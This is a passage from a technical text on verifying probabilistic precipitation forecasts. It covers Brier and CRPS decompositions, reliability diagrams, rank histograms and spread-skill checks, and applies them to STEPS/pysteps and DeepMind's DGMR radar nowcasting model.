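The Brier skill score has the same form as the CRPS skill score, with Brier scores in place of CRPS. The usual reference states the base rate every time, and its Brier score is the uncertainty term. The skill score is then

$$\text{BSS} = 1-\frac{\text{BS}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{0.0539-0.0060}{0.1539} = 0.31.$$

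A group therefore adds to skill if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal base-rate line, and subtracts from skill if its point is closer to the base-rate line. In the example, the 50% point is 10 percentage points below the diagonal and 21 above the base rate, so it adds to skill, as do the other two. Software such as *RelDiag*, from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), draws the base rate as a "no-resolution" line and adds a "no-skill" line halfway between it and the diagonal.

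The forecaster couldn't have known in advance that it would rain on 19% of these days. If the long-run frequency had been 10%, a reference forecast of 10% would have scored 0.162, and the forecaster's skill would have been 0.35. Pooling places with different climates also inflates skill. Suppose a test combines equal numbers of forecasts from a dry site, where it rains 5% of the time, and a wet one, where it rains 35% of the time. A forecaster who always states each site's own frequency has a skill of 0.14 against the pooled base rate of 20%, without knowing anything about the day's weather.

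### What relabelling can gain

If the forecaster had said 5%, 40% and 75% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%, the reliability term would have been zero. The Brier score would have fallen by 0.006, to 0.100, and the skill score would have risen from 0.31 to 0.35.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Siegert with using this relabelling to explain all three terms. Reliability is the original score minus the relabelled score (0.106 − 0.100). Resolution is the score of the constant base rate minus the relabelled score (0.1539 − 0.100), and uncertainty is the score of the base rate itself. This method also works for other scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the three-term split to strictly proper scores for events with more than two outcomes, such as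 classes of rain amount.

The gain of 0.006 is biased slightly upward because the new labels come from the same days used to score them. If the forecaster applied them to another 1,000 independent days with the same underlying frequencies, the expected gain would be about 0.005.

Relabelling also can't separate days that received the same label. Suppose a band of steady rain was approaching on half of the 50% days, and it rained on 70 of those 100 days. The other half had scattered showers nearby, and it rained on 10 of 100. The total is still 80 out of 200, so the diagram doesn't change, although the forecaster understated the chance for the bands and overstated it for the showers. Stating 70% for the bands and 10% for the showers, instead of 40% for both, would lower the Brier score by a further 0.018, three times the gain from relabelling. To do this, the forecaster needs information about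 the type of rain, which the old percentages don't contain.

### How bins change the picture

A neural network or a statistical correction can produce a 31.4% chance of rain one day and 31.7% the next, so testers usually group forecasts with similar probabilities into bins. *Increasing the accuracy and resolution of precipitation forecasts using deep generative models* (Price and Rasp, 2022) tested a network that adds detail to coarse global rain forecasts. Its reliability diagrams for rain above 1, 5 and 10 mm used probabilities calculated from 10 ensemble members and bins 20 percentage points wide. With 10 members, probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% fall exactly on the bin boundaries, so the plotted points depend on which neighbouring bin those forecasts are put in.

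Wide bins can hide errors. If rain follows 10 of 100 forecasts of 0% and 10 of 100 forecasts of 20%, a bin containing both has an average stated chance of 10% and an observed frequency of 10%. Its point is on the diagonal, although both stated chances were wrong. Murphy's formula is also not exact when a bin contains different stated chances. Narrow bins can show errors that aren't real, because each observed frequency is based on few forecasts. If every forecast has its own bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

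Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted statistically corrected forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, Niger, for 92 days in 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams differed drastically, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp upward spike that the others lacked. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin doesn't reliably solve the problem, because many forecasts may share a value at a bin's edge.

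### Consistency bars

Even a calibrated forecaster's points rarely lie exactly on the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced consistency bars in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* to show how much scatter to expect. A computer simulates rain or no rain for each forecast, using the stated chance as the true probability, and recalculates the observed frequencies. It repeats this many times, and the bar for each point spans the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies.

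For the airport forecaster, these bars run from about 8% to 12%, 44% to 56%, and 85% to 95%. The observed frequencies of 5%, 40% and 75% are all outside their bars, so chance is a poor explanation for the over-forecasting. If there were only 20 forecasts of 50%, a frequency of 40% would mean 8 wet days, and a calibrated forecaster would see 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time. In a diagram with ten points, on average one will be outside its 90% bar even when the forecasts are calibrated.

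The simulation treats each forecast as independent. This is reasonable for widely spaced days but not for 1,000 neighbouring cells on one radar map, where a single misplaced shower can affect hundreds of forecasts. The bars are much too short in that case. Simulating whole rain events would be safer, but it requires a model of how the cells depend on each other. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge that their own uncertainty bands have the same limitation.

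### Replacing bins with isotonic regression

CORP, the method Dimitriadis and colleagues propose, chooses the groups automatically. It assumes that rain becomes no less frequent as the stated chance rises, and uses isotonic regression to find the curve with this property that best fits the outcomes. The procedure starts with the observed frequency for each distinct stated chance. Whenever a frequency is lower than the one before it, it pools the two groups, repeating this until no decreases remain.

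| Stated chance | Wet days | Observed frequency | CORP frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 of 40 | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 34% |
| 40% | 9 of 30 | 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

In this invented example, the frequency drops from 40% to 30%, so the procedure combines the two middle groups into 17 wet days out of 50. The resulting flat stretch works like a bin, but the data determine its edges. The airport forecaster's frequencies already rise from 5% to 40% to 75%, so CORP leaves them unchanged. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, proves that in such cases CORP's miscalibration and discrimination terms equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

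CORP's assumption that the curve rises could hide a real fault. If, because of false radar echoes, rain followed a system's 60% forecasts less often than its 50% forecasts, CORP would show a flat stretch instead of a dip. But most dips in small samples are noise. In simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning scheme tested, at every sample size, though those simulations used calibrated forecasts, for which the assumption holds.

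CORP gives these results for four kinds of forecast at Niamey. Climatology here is a reference forecast based on past rain frequencies, and the statistical model doesn't use the ECMWF ensemble.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
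| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty was 0.244, so the uncorrected ensemble did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. It still distinguished wet days from dry ones better than climatology did. Perfect relabelling would have lowered its score to 0.200, but with only 92 days, some of that apparent gain comes from fitting noise. The actual correction removed most of the miscalibration but also lost about a third of the discrimination. The airport forecaster, by contrast, would gain little from relabelling and much more from better information.

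### Splitting CRPS

The simplest way to split CRPS is to split the Brier score at each threshold and add up the parts. Arnold and colleagues object that this relabels each threshold separately, so the results can contradict each other. A relabelled forecast might give a higher chance of rain exceeding 5 mm than of rain exceeding 1 mm.

Grouping identical forecasts, as Murphy did, does not help with whole distributions, because two ensembles almost never have exactly the same members. Each group then contains one forecast, and relabelling replaces it with the amount that fell, so the miscalibration term equals the entire CRPS.

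Hans Hersbach's decomposition of 2000 uses the gaps between sorted members instead. In an ensemble of $m$ members, the forecast chance that the observation is below the gap between member $\ell$ and the next is $\ell/m$. Hersbach compares this with how often the observation actually is below the gap, giving more weight to occasions when the gap is wide. If $g_\ell$ is the average width of the gap and $o_\ell$ is the weighted frequency, the reliability term is

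$$\sum_\ell g_\ell\left(\frac{\ell}{m}-o_\ell\right)^2,$$

with extra terms for observations outside the ensemble. An observation inside a gap counts partly as below it. Arnold and colleagues use a modified version that drops the extra terms and counts such an observation fully as below the gap, which also handles observations equal to a member.

Suppose the five-member nowcast of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 mm/h is issued many times, and 70% of those occasions are dry, 20% have 4 mm/h and 10% have 6 mm/h. The nowcast gives a 60% chance of no rain, which occurs 70% of the time, and an 80% chance of at most 4 mm/h, which occurs 90% of the time. The modified reliability term weights the squares of these differences by the gaps between members, which are 4 and 2 mm/h. It is $4 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$ mm/h, out of a CRPS of 1.08 mm/h.

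Hersbach's method calculates resolution by subtraction, which can give strange results. In an example adapted from Arnold and colleagues, the two ensemble members are always 1 and 4 mm/h, while the observation is 2 mm/h half the time and 3 mm/h otherwise. The ensemble is too spread out, but the original decomposition gives a reliability term of zero, meaning perfect calibration, and a resolution of −0.5. The modified version gives a reliability term of 0.75 and a resolution of 0.25, although a forecast that never changes has no resolution. Replacing the forecast with climatology would lower the CRPS from 0.75 to 0.25, so the reliability term should be 0.5 and the resolution zero.

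The isotonic decomposition by Arnold and colleagues gives those values by extending CORP from single probabilities to whole distributions. If one forecast gives at least as high a chance as another of exceeding every threshold, the same must hold for their relabelled versions. Among the sets of distributions that satisfy this rule, the method picks the one with the lowest average CRPS, then follows the same steps as for the Brier score.

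Arnold and colleagues compared the methods on ECMWF's 52-member, one-day-ahead forecasts of 24-hour rain at Frankfurt. The CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm.

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Identical distributions | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Miscalibration therefore accounts for 11% of the CRPS by one method and 45% by another. Arnold and colleagues prefer the isotonic method because it tests whole distributions and its terms can't be negative. But its figure may be too high. Many pairs of ensembles have no clear order, because one gives a higher chance of light rain and the other a higher chance of heavy rain. The isotonic rule doesn't constrain such pairs, so with few comparable forecasts the relabelled distributions come close to the observations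 themselves. A correction therefore wouldn't necessarily lower the CRPS by 0.34 mm on new days. Fitting a correction on one period and scoring it on another would measure the actual gain.

*Decompositions of the mean crps*, the published version of the paper, describes such a test for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. Corrections fitted on data from 2007 to 2014 considerably improved the CRPS in 2015 and 2016, so the uncorrected ensemble really was poorly calibrated. Corrections with fixed-shape curves kept more of the discrimination than more flexible ones but were less well calibrated. The CRPS got worse as the lead time increased from one day to five because discrimination fell.

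For nowcasts, the choice of method also depends on computing time. The isotonic method compares every forecast with every other, and the paper recommends it for fewer than 100,000 cases, but a single UK radar map has almost two million cells. Testers can apply the isotonic method to a sample of cells or use Hersbach's method on all of them, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of forecasts.

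## STEPS and pysteps: checking the spread of a noise-driven ensemble

To check whether an ensemble's members are far enough apart, testers supplement the reliability diagram by comparing the observation with the members themselves. STEPS, the Short-Term Ensemble Prediction System, is a good first case because much of its spread comes from random noise that its designers deliberately add. Bowler, Pierce and Seed (2006) described the system, which the UK Met Office and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology had developed together. Pulkkinen, Nerini and colleagues (2019) introduced *pysteps*, a free Python library that lets anyone run STEPS. The Met Office (2025) still lists STEPS, alongside machine-learning models, among the methods its rain nowcasting software supports.

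### How STEPS makes a member

STEPS starts from ordinary extrapolation, which shifts the latest radar map along the estimated motion of the rain. Pulkkinen and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the motion, and the resulting scores differed by less than 2%. Growth and decay cause much larger errors, and small features change faster than large ones. A shower may last 20 minutes inside a rain band that lasts for hours, so STEPS treats each spatial scale separately:

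1. It converts rain rates to logarithms, which brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. In pysteps, dry cells get a fixed low value equivalent to about 0.03 mm/h.
2. It splits the map by scale, using a Fourier transform. One of the resulting maps contains only features hundreds of kilometres across, and another only features of a kilometre or two. Adding all the maps together restores the original.
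3. It shifts earlier radar maps forward so that they line up with the latest one, and measures how strongly successive maps correlate at each scale.
4. It generates noise that looks like rain. The program puts a random number in every cell and filters the result so that broad and fine patterns are about as strong in the noise as in the latest radar map.
5. For every five-minute step, it keeps part of the old pattern at each scale and replaces the rest with noise.
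6. It adds the scales back together and moves the result along with the rain.

Suppose that successive patterns at some scale have a correlation of $\phi$. In the simplest version of step 5, the new pattern is

$$\phi \times \text{old pattern} + \sqrt{1-\phi^2} \times \text{noise}.$$

If the old pattern and the noise each have a variance of 1, so does the new pattern, because $\phi^2 + (1-\phi^2) = 1$. The members therefore don't fade with lead time as an average would. If $\phi$ is 0.99 for a broad rain band and 0.80 for showers, after half an hour the original pattern supplies 89% of the variance at the scale of the band but only 7% at the scale of the showers. The band is therefore in much the same place in every member, while the showers inside it differ from member to member.

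Each member also gets its own motion error, which in pysteps is the same across the whole map and grows with lead time. *Development and verification of a real-time stochastic precipitation nowcasting system* (Foresti, Reyniers and colleagues, 2016) describes the Belgian version, which multiplies all speeds by one random factor per member. This factor is between 0.71 and 1.41 about two-thirds of the time.

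Finally, the program usually adjusts the rain amounts in each member so that their distribution matches the latest radar map. A mask also keeps the noise from creating rain far from existing rain. Each member then has about as much heavy rain as the latest map, but in different places. These steps keep the maps realistic, but they also prevent any member from showing rain intensifying across the whole area or a thunderstorm forming in a large dry region.

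By default, pysteps makes 24 members, but larger ensembles are practical. Pulkkinen and colleagues produced 48 members for Switzerland, up to an hour ahead, in about two minutes on four processor cores, which is less than the five minutes between radar maps.

### Where the observation ranks

A rank histogram counts how often the observation takes each position, or rank, when it is sorted together with the ensemble members. If the observation comes from the same distribution as the members, every rank is equally likely. With four members there are five ranks, so each should occur in 20% of cases.

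| Members (mm/h) | Observed (mm/h) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, at random |

The last two rows show how testers handle ties. The rank is one, plus the number of members below the observation, plus a random whole number from zero to the number of members equal to it. If every tie went to the lowest rank, rank 1 would have a large spike just because most of the map is dry.

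Tiny forecast amounts can prevent ties between an ensemble member and the observation when both are effectively dry. If a program forecasts 0.001 mm/h where the radar shows zero, the observation ranks below that member. In *IRENE*, Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on Italian radar maps and set everything below 0.037 mm/h to zero before ranking.

Random tie-breaking can hide poor calibration when most of the map is dry. Suppose that in 90% of cells the observation and all four members are dry. Random tie-breaking splits those cells evenly among the five ranks, adding 18 percentage points to each. If the observation is above every member in 40% of the remaining cells, which is twice as often as it should be, the top rank rises only to 22%, compared with 20% in a flat histogram. An almost flat histogram from a mostly dry map is therefore weak evidence of calibration.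 This is one reason the choice of test cases matters, as a later section on selected test sets shows.

### Shapes, and the reliability index

These invented histograms for a four-member ensemble show the common faults.

| Shape | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% | Too little spread |
| Dome | 10% | 22% | 36% | 22% | 10% | Too much spread |
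| Rising slope | 5% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 35% | Forecasts too dry |
| Falling slope | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | Forecasts too wet |

The reliability index reduces a histogram to one number by adding up its departures from flat. If $f_r$ is the fraction of observations with rank $r$, the index for $M$ members is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{M+1}\left|f_r-\frac{1}{M+1}\right|.$$

It is zero for a flat histogram. All four histograms in the table have an index of 0.40, so it measures the size of a fault but not its kind. It also depends on the numbers of members and cases. With 100 independent cases, chance alone gives a calibrated ensemble an average index of about 0.16 if it has four members and 0.38 if it has 24. Comparisons are therefore safest between ensembles of the same size on the same cases. (Some papers use a different summary. Camilletti and colleagues, for example, take the root mean square of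 the departures.)

A low reliability index doesn't guarantee calibration. Thomas Hamill warned in 2001 that a flat histogram can come from opposite errors that cancel. For example, a system might be too dry in rain bands, which gives the rising slope in the table, and too wet in showers, which gives the falling slope. If bands and showers are equally common, every rank averages exactly 20% and the index is zero. Gneiting and colleagues took the forecaster with three students in their simulation, whose 90% intervals looked right although every forecast was wrong, from Hamill's demonstration.

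Opposite biases can also produce a U-shaped histogram. If the forecasts are much too dry on half the occasions and much too wet on the other half, the observation is often outside the ensemble even when the spread is right. Adding noise would flatten the histogram without fixing either bias. Separate histograms for groups that the forecaster could have identified in advance, such as lead times, seasons or types of weather, help reveal these biases.

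### Comparing spread with error

The other standard check compares the spread of the members with the error of their mean. Let the predictive distribution have variance $\sigma^2$. If it is correct, the observation is one draw from it, with an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from the centre. The mean of $M$ independent members misses the centre too, by $\sigma^2/M$ on average. The two contributions add up:

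$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean} = \frac{M+1}{M} \times \text{mean ensemble variance}.$$

The ensemble variance here is the sum of the members' squared distances from their mean, divided by $M-1$. The spread-skill ratio is the square root of the right-hand side divided by that of the left, so it is 1 for a calibrated ensemble and below 1 for an underdispersed one.

Published ratios often omit the factor $(M+1)/M$, which gives a calibrated ensemble a ratio of 0.89 with four members and 0.98 with 20. Also dividing the squared distances by $M$ instead of $M-1$ lowers these to 0.77 and 0.95. A small ensemble can therefore look underdispersed purely because of the formula.

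The relation should hold case by case, not just on average. Suppose the right variance is 1 for steady rain and 9 for showers, and that both are equally common. An ensemble with a constant variance of 5 passes the average test, but its standard deviation of 2.24 is more than twice the right value for steady rain and a quarter too small for showers. Because the spread is constant, users can't tell from it which forecasts are more uncertain.

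One forecast can't show this, because a single error may be small by luck. Testers can sort the forecasts by variance, divide them into groups and check the relation within each group. They should average the variances rather than the standard deviations. If a perfect ensemble has a standard deviation of 1 in half its forecasts and 3 in the other half, the average standard deviation is 2, but the root mean square error is 2.24. Averaging the standard deviations would therefore make the ensemble look too narrow.

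Bias also lowers the ratio. If a large ensemble has the right spread of 2 mm/h but its mean is always 1.5 mm/h too low, the ratio is 0.8. The rank histogram would help distinguish bias from lack of spread, since a slope points to bias and a symmetrical U to lack of spread.

### What tests of STEPS found

Pulkkinen and colleagues tested pysteps on ten 12-hour rain events in Switzerland, most of them convective. They judged its forecasts of the chance of rain above 0.1 mm/h to be reliable and sharp for up to two hours, reporting that the reliability curve stayed within 25 percentage points of the diagonal. That standard is generous, because it would allow rain to follow only 45% of the forecasts that gave it a 70% chance. For rain above 5 mm/h, the curve was well off the diagonal after 45 minutes.

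The rank histograms had too many observations at both ends, and 10–15% fell outside the 24-member ensemble. A calibrated ensemble of that size has a flat histogram with 25 ranks, two of which lie outside the ensemble, so it would leave out 8% of observations, not none as the paper states. The excess was therefore modest. The paper's result for 96 members, with less than 15% outside after 20 minutes, is less reassuring than it sounds, because a calibrated ensemble of that size would leave out only 2%.

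Observations fell above every ensemble member more often than below every member. Pulkkinen and colleagues attribute this largely to new thunderstorms, which the noise can't reproduce. Estimating the rain statistics in local windows, instead of over the whole country, reduced the share of observations above the ensemble from about 13% to 8% at 30 minutes, but made the forecasts slightly less sharp. This suggests that some of the misses came from applying one set of noise statistics to different kinds of weather.

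The Swiss tests also compared nowcasts with and without splitting the rain by scale. With eight scales, the rank histogram at 60 minutes was flat except for the top rank. Without the split, small features lasted too long and the histogram was dome-shaped, a sign of too much spread. Yet the reliability diagrams for 0.1 and 1 mm/h were good in both cases, and a plot of spread against error showed no excess spread.

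The plot may have missed the fault because, according to the paper, the researchers used the average error of the individual members, not the error of the ensemble mean. The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance around that mean, so this error is essentially always at least as large as the spread, however overdispersed the ensemble is. A large calibrated ensemble would have a ratio of spread to error of about 0.71, not 1.

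Foresti and colleagues ran 20 members on four events that had flooded sewers in Ghent and Leuven, and published the spread for two of them. Five minutes ahead, the spread was 60% of the error of the ensemble mean in the Ghent event of January 2014 and 70% in the Leuven event of July 2014. At later lead times it was 75–90% in Ghent and 75–80% in Leuven. The small number of members explains little of this shortfall, since a calibrated ensemble of 20 would have a spread of about 98% of the error, or 95% if the variance is calculated by dividing by 20 instead of 19.

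In the Leuven event, the rank histogram got worse while the ratio improved. The observation was above all 20 members in about 16% of cases at 5 minutes and more than 30% at 60 minutes, compared with 5% for a calibrated ensemble. It was below all of them in 8% of cases at both lead times. The two checks can disagree because squared error gives most weight to the heaviest rain, while the histogram counts every cell equally. Foresti and colleagues suspect that the program smoothed away small intense features by interpolating repeatedly as it moved the rain. Later, pysteps avoided most of this smoothing by interpolating only once, at the end.

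Neither the Swiss nor the Belgian test reported CRPS. Camilletti and colleagues did so for a ten-member STEPS ensemble, run with pysteps on 256 km squares of the Italian radar map. Two hours ahead, its CRPS was 0.64 mm/h, about 17% higher than that of neural networks trained on Italian data. The researchers had selected the cases to favour rain, so the same system would probably have a much lower CRPS in ordinary weather. The middle of the STEPS rank histogram was nearly flat, but the top rank had grown to about 15%, compared with 9% for a calibrated ensemble. The surplus of observations above every member thus appeared in all three countries. (The next section compares pysteps with DGMR, the generative network.)

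### Blending with a weather model

Extrapolation eventually runs out of rain to move, because the radar can't detect rain beyond its range. Numerical weather prediction covers that area. In *Scale-dependent blending of ensemble rainfall nowcasts and numerical weather prediction*, Imhoff, De Cruz and colleagues (2023) added to pysteps a method from the original STEPS that combines the two.

At each spatial scale, the program estimates how well the extrapolated and simulated rain will each correlate with future radar observations. The source with the higher correlation gets more weight, and noise supplies the variance that neither explains. If both have a correlation of 0.6 at some scale, each contributes 18% of the variance and noise the other 64%. The extrapolation's correlation starts at 1 and falls fastest at small scales. The simulation's correlation starts at its current value and drifts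 towards its recent average.

The test covered three periods of heavy rain in Belgium and the southern Netherlands in 2021, including the July storm that caused catastrophic floods. Imhoff and colleagues issued 1,544 forecasts, one every five minutes, each with 48 members and extending up to 12 hours ahead. They compared these with three alternatives: a 48-member nowcast without the weather model, a single run of the weather model, and a simpler blend that switched gradually from nowcast to model between one and three hours ahead.

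Averaged over the radar area, the STEPS blend had the lowest CRPS in the January event and about the same CRPS as the nowcast alone in June and July. The nowcast alone also had a lower CRPS than the weather model for the full 12 hours in June and July, even though it often had no rain left after about six hours. The CRPS probably overstated the nowcast's skill, because most grid cells are dry and the weather model was only a single forecast. The weather model's CSI for rain above 1 mm/h overtook the nowcast's after 2.5 to 6 hours.

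Results for river catchments are closer to what a flood forecaster needs. In one forecast from 29 June, the nowcast had a lower CRPS than the weather model over the whole radar area at every lead time, but its predicted rainfall totals for three catchments stopped growing after about six hours and ended up too low. Over the whole June event, the weather model and the simpler blend beat the STEPS blend in two of the four catchments at most lead times beyond one or two hours. The two blends also differed less for rainfall totals than for rain at a given moment.

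The simpler blend has a calibration problem after three hours, because by then it consists entirely of the single weather model run and its 48 members are identical. The STEPS blend keeps some spread by continuing to add noise, but the two scores in the main comparison, CRPS and CSI, don't show whether this was the right amount. Blended forecasts were also slow, taking 120 to 165 minutes to compute on four processor cores, though the researchers expected more cores and a coarser grid to shorten this considerably.

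### When the radar is wrong

All these tests treat radar estimates as the rain that fell. Suppose a large ensemble represents the true rain perfectly, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the radar adds an independent random error with variance $\tau^2$. The mean squared difference between the ensemble mean and the radar is then $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, so the spread-skill ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

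Radar error makes a well-calibrated ensemble look too narrow, especially at short lead times, when the true uncertainty is small. If the radar error is 0.5 mm/h, the spread-error ratio is 0.71 when the spread is also 0.5 mm/h, and 0.97 once the spread has grown to 2 mm/h. Radar error also pushes some observations outside the ensemble, which makes the rank histogram U-shaped.

Radar error may partly explain why the Belgian ensembles looked narrowest at five minutes. Foresti and colleagues point out that the same echo can come from different rain rates, depending on drop size, and that this relation varies in space and time. They also suggest other causes, including an overly smooth motion field and a mismatch in how they calculated five-minute rainfall totals for forecasts and observations. Radar error would have to be about 1.3 times the ensemble spread to account for the whole gap in Ghent.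 Random error is also a poor explanation for the lopsided Leuven histogram, since it should push observations out at both ends.

Some of the narrowness is probably real. The Belgian members all started from the same radar map, so they shared any error in it. An ensemble meant to represent the true rain should include this uncertainty from the start. Seed, Pierce and Norman (2013), in *Formulation and evaluation of a scale decomposition‐based stochastic precipitation nowcast scheme*, revised STEPS to include radar errors. The Belgian system left this option out to keep the model simple, and the first version of pysteps did not offer it.

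Error in the radar map used for checking needs a different correction. A tester can add simulated radar error to each member before ranking the observation, or subtract $\tau^2$ from the mean squared error before calculating the ratio. Both require a good estimate of the radar error. If the estimate is too high, an underdispersed ensemble will pass.

Radar errors are also not always independent from one map to the next. In one Ghent event, melting snow made the echoes too strong in a ring around the Zaventem radar. Extrapolation moved the excess rain with the wind, but the ring in the observations stayed in place, so the comparison showed forecast errors near the radar that had nothing to do with the weather. A shared bias can also make a nowcast look better than it is. If the radar underestimates rain everywhere, a nowcast that starts from its maps will be too low by a similar amount and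 still match the observations. Imhoff and colleagues acknowledge that using radar as the truth favours nowcasts over weather models, which don't start from the same maps.

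## DGMR: equal scores per cell, unequal rain fields

In 2021, DeepMind and the UK Met Office introduced DGMR, a deep generative model of rainfall. Unlike STEPS, it learns from past radar maps how rain can vary over the next 90 minutes. DGMR is now mainly of historical interest as a forecasting system, but its test clearly shows that methods with similar CRPS in each cell can produce very different rain fields. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues first described it in a preprint. The journal version, *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021), has slightly different figures and adds a correction for the ensemble's spread.

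### How DGMR makes a member

DGMR's generator network takes a set of random numbers and four radar maps covering the previous 20 minutes, and produces 18 maps, one for every five minutes up to 90 minutes ahead. Running it again with new random numbers gives a different ensemble member. Generating one member for the whole UK takes about 1.3 seconds on a graphics processor.

The generator draws eight random numbers for each 32 km square and uses them for all 18 lead times. It refines this coarse grid to 1 km cells, so neighbouring cells share much of their random input. A single member can therefore have a shower that covers several cells and lasts for several lead times.

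DGMR is trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN). Two other networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish real radar maps from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce maps that they misclassify. The spatial discriminator receives single maps and discourages blur, because blurry maps are easy to distinguish from radar. The temporal discriminator receives whole sequences, including the four observed maps at the start, and discourages rain that jumps from one map to the next. When trained with only the discriminators, DGMR was about as accurate as a forecast that holds the latest radar map constant.

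The developers therefore added a penalty for cell-by-cell differences between the observed rain and the average of six members. This leaves the members freer to differ than a penalty on each one separately, which would have pushed them all towards the same central forecast.

The penalty is the absolute error multiplied by a weight, which is the observed rain rate plus one, up to a maximum of 24. (The printed formula has "max" where the description implies "min".) Minimizing this penalty doesn't necessarily make the ensemble mean match the true mean. In the earlier example cell (0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 mm/h), the true mean is 2 mm/h, but the weighted error is lowest when the ensemble mean is 4 mm/h. The discriminators should partly counteract this overestimate, since maps with too much rain are easier to tell from real ones.

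### The test on UK radar from 2019

Ravuri and colleagues trained DGMR on UK radar from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on 66,851 examples from 2019, scoring a 64 km square in the middle of each. They sampled rainy cases more often and weighted the scores to compensate. They used 20-member ensembles and computed the fair version of the CRPS.

One competing method was pysteps, which received radar data from a larger area than the networks did because this improved its scores. Another was a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, which produced a single map for each lead time. The third was an "axial attention" network adapted from an earlier system, MetNet. It gives each cell a distribution over 32 classes of rain rate, and sampling a map from it means drawing a value for each cell separately.

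For single cells, DGMR, pysteps and the axial attention network had similar CRPS. The researchers then scored the average and the maximum rain over squares 4 and 16 km wide. DGMR and pysteps still did well, and DGMR did better than pysteps on the maximum. The axial attention network did worse than every other method. Its gap to DGMR was statistically significant even after a temperature adjustment to its probabilities (explained in a later section).

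Tests on US radar gave consistent results. The preprint also divided the UK cases by type of rain, and DGMR did particularly well when there was no weather front, when rain is especially hard to predict.

### Two neighbouring cells

Suppose two neighbouring cells each have a 50% chance of no rain and a 50% chance of 4 mm/h. If every shower covers both cells, they are always both wet or both dry. If rain in one cell is independent of rain in the other, all four combinations of wet and dry are equally likely. Each cell's own distribution, called its marginal, is the same in both cases.

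Someone interested in one cell could use either forecast, but the choice matters to someone responsible for a drain under both cells. If the rain in the two cells is linked, there is a 50% chance that both get 4 mm/h and a 50% chance that at least one gets wet. If the rain is independent, those chances are 25% and 75%.

If the real rain is linked, both forecasts have a per-cell CRPS of 1.00 mm/h on every occasion. Each gives a 50% chance of exceeding every threshold below 4 mm/h, so the squared error at each of those thresholds is $0.5^2$ whether or not it rains, and $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1$.

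The two forecasts score differently on the average rain over the two cells. The true average is either 0 or 4 mm/h. The linked forecast gives each value a 50% chance, so it scores 1.00 again. The independent forecast gives a 25% chance of 0, 50% of 2 mm/h and 25% of 4 mm/h. When both cells are dry, it scores $0.75^2 \times 2 + 0.25^2 \times 2 = 1.25$, and by symmetry it scores the same when both are wet.

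The difference grows with block size. This table assumes the real rain is either 0 or 4 mm/h over the whole block.

| Cells in the block | Linked forecast, average or maximum | Independent forecast, average | Independent forecast, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 (a 4 km square) | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 256 (a 16 km square) | 1.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

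In a large block, independent wet and dry cells average out to about 2 mm/h in every member. The ensemble is then little better than a single forecast of 2 mm/h, which is always wrong by 2 mm/h. Nearly every member has at least one wet cell, so its maximum is 4 mm/h. Cells in real rain fields are less tightly linked than in this example, so it exaggerates the effect.

Ravuri and colleagues tried to link the cells in the axial attention network's output with a Gaussian copula, which draws correlated random numbers and uses them to pick an amount from each cell's distribution. This leaves the probabilities for single cells unchanged. In the best version, the correlations faded over about 25 km and 60 minutes. The maps were still physically implausible because the correlations were the same everywhere and in all weather, while a narrow line of storms and a broad band of drizzle need different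 correlations.

### Pooled CRPS and the alternatives

To calculate average-pooled CRPS, a tester averages each ensemble member's rain over a block of $K \times K$ cells, does the same for the observation, and calculates CRPS from these averages. The final score is the mean over many blocks. Max-pooled CRPS uses the highest rain rate in each block instead of the average. The tester must pool each member separately, because averaging the cells' probabilities would discard information about how rain in different cells varies together.

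Ravuri and colleagues describe pooled CRPS as a crude proxy for tasks such as flood prediction, which depend on the total or peak rain over a catchment. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) still used it to evaluate a global weather model, with blocks from 120 to 3,828 km across.

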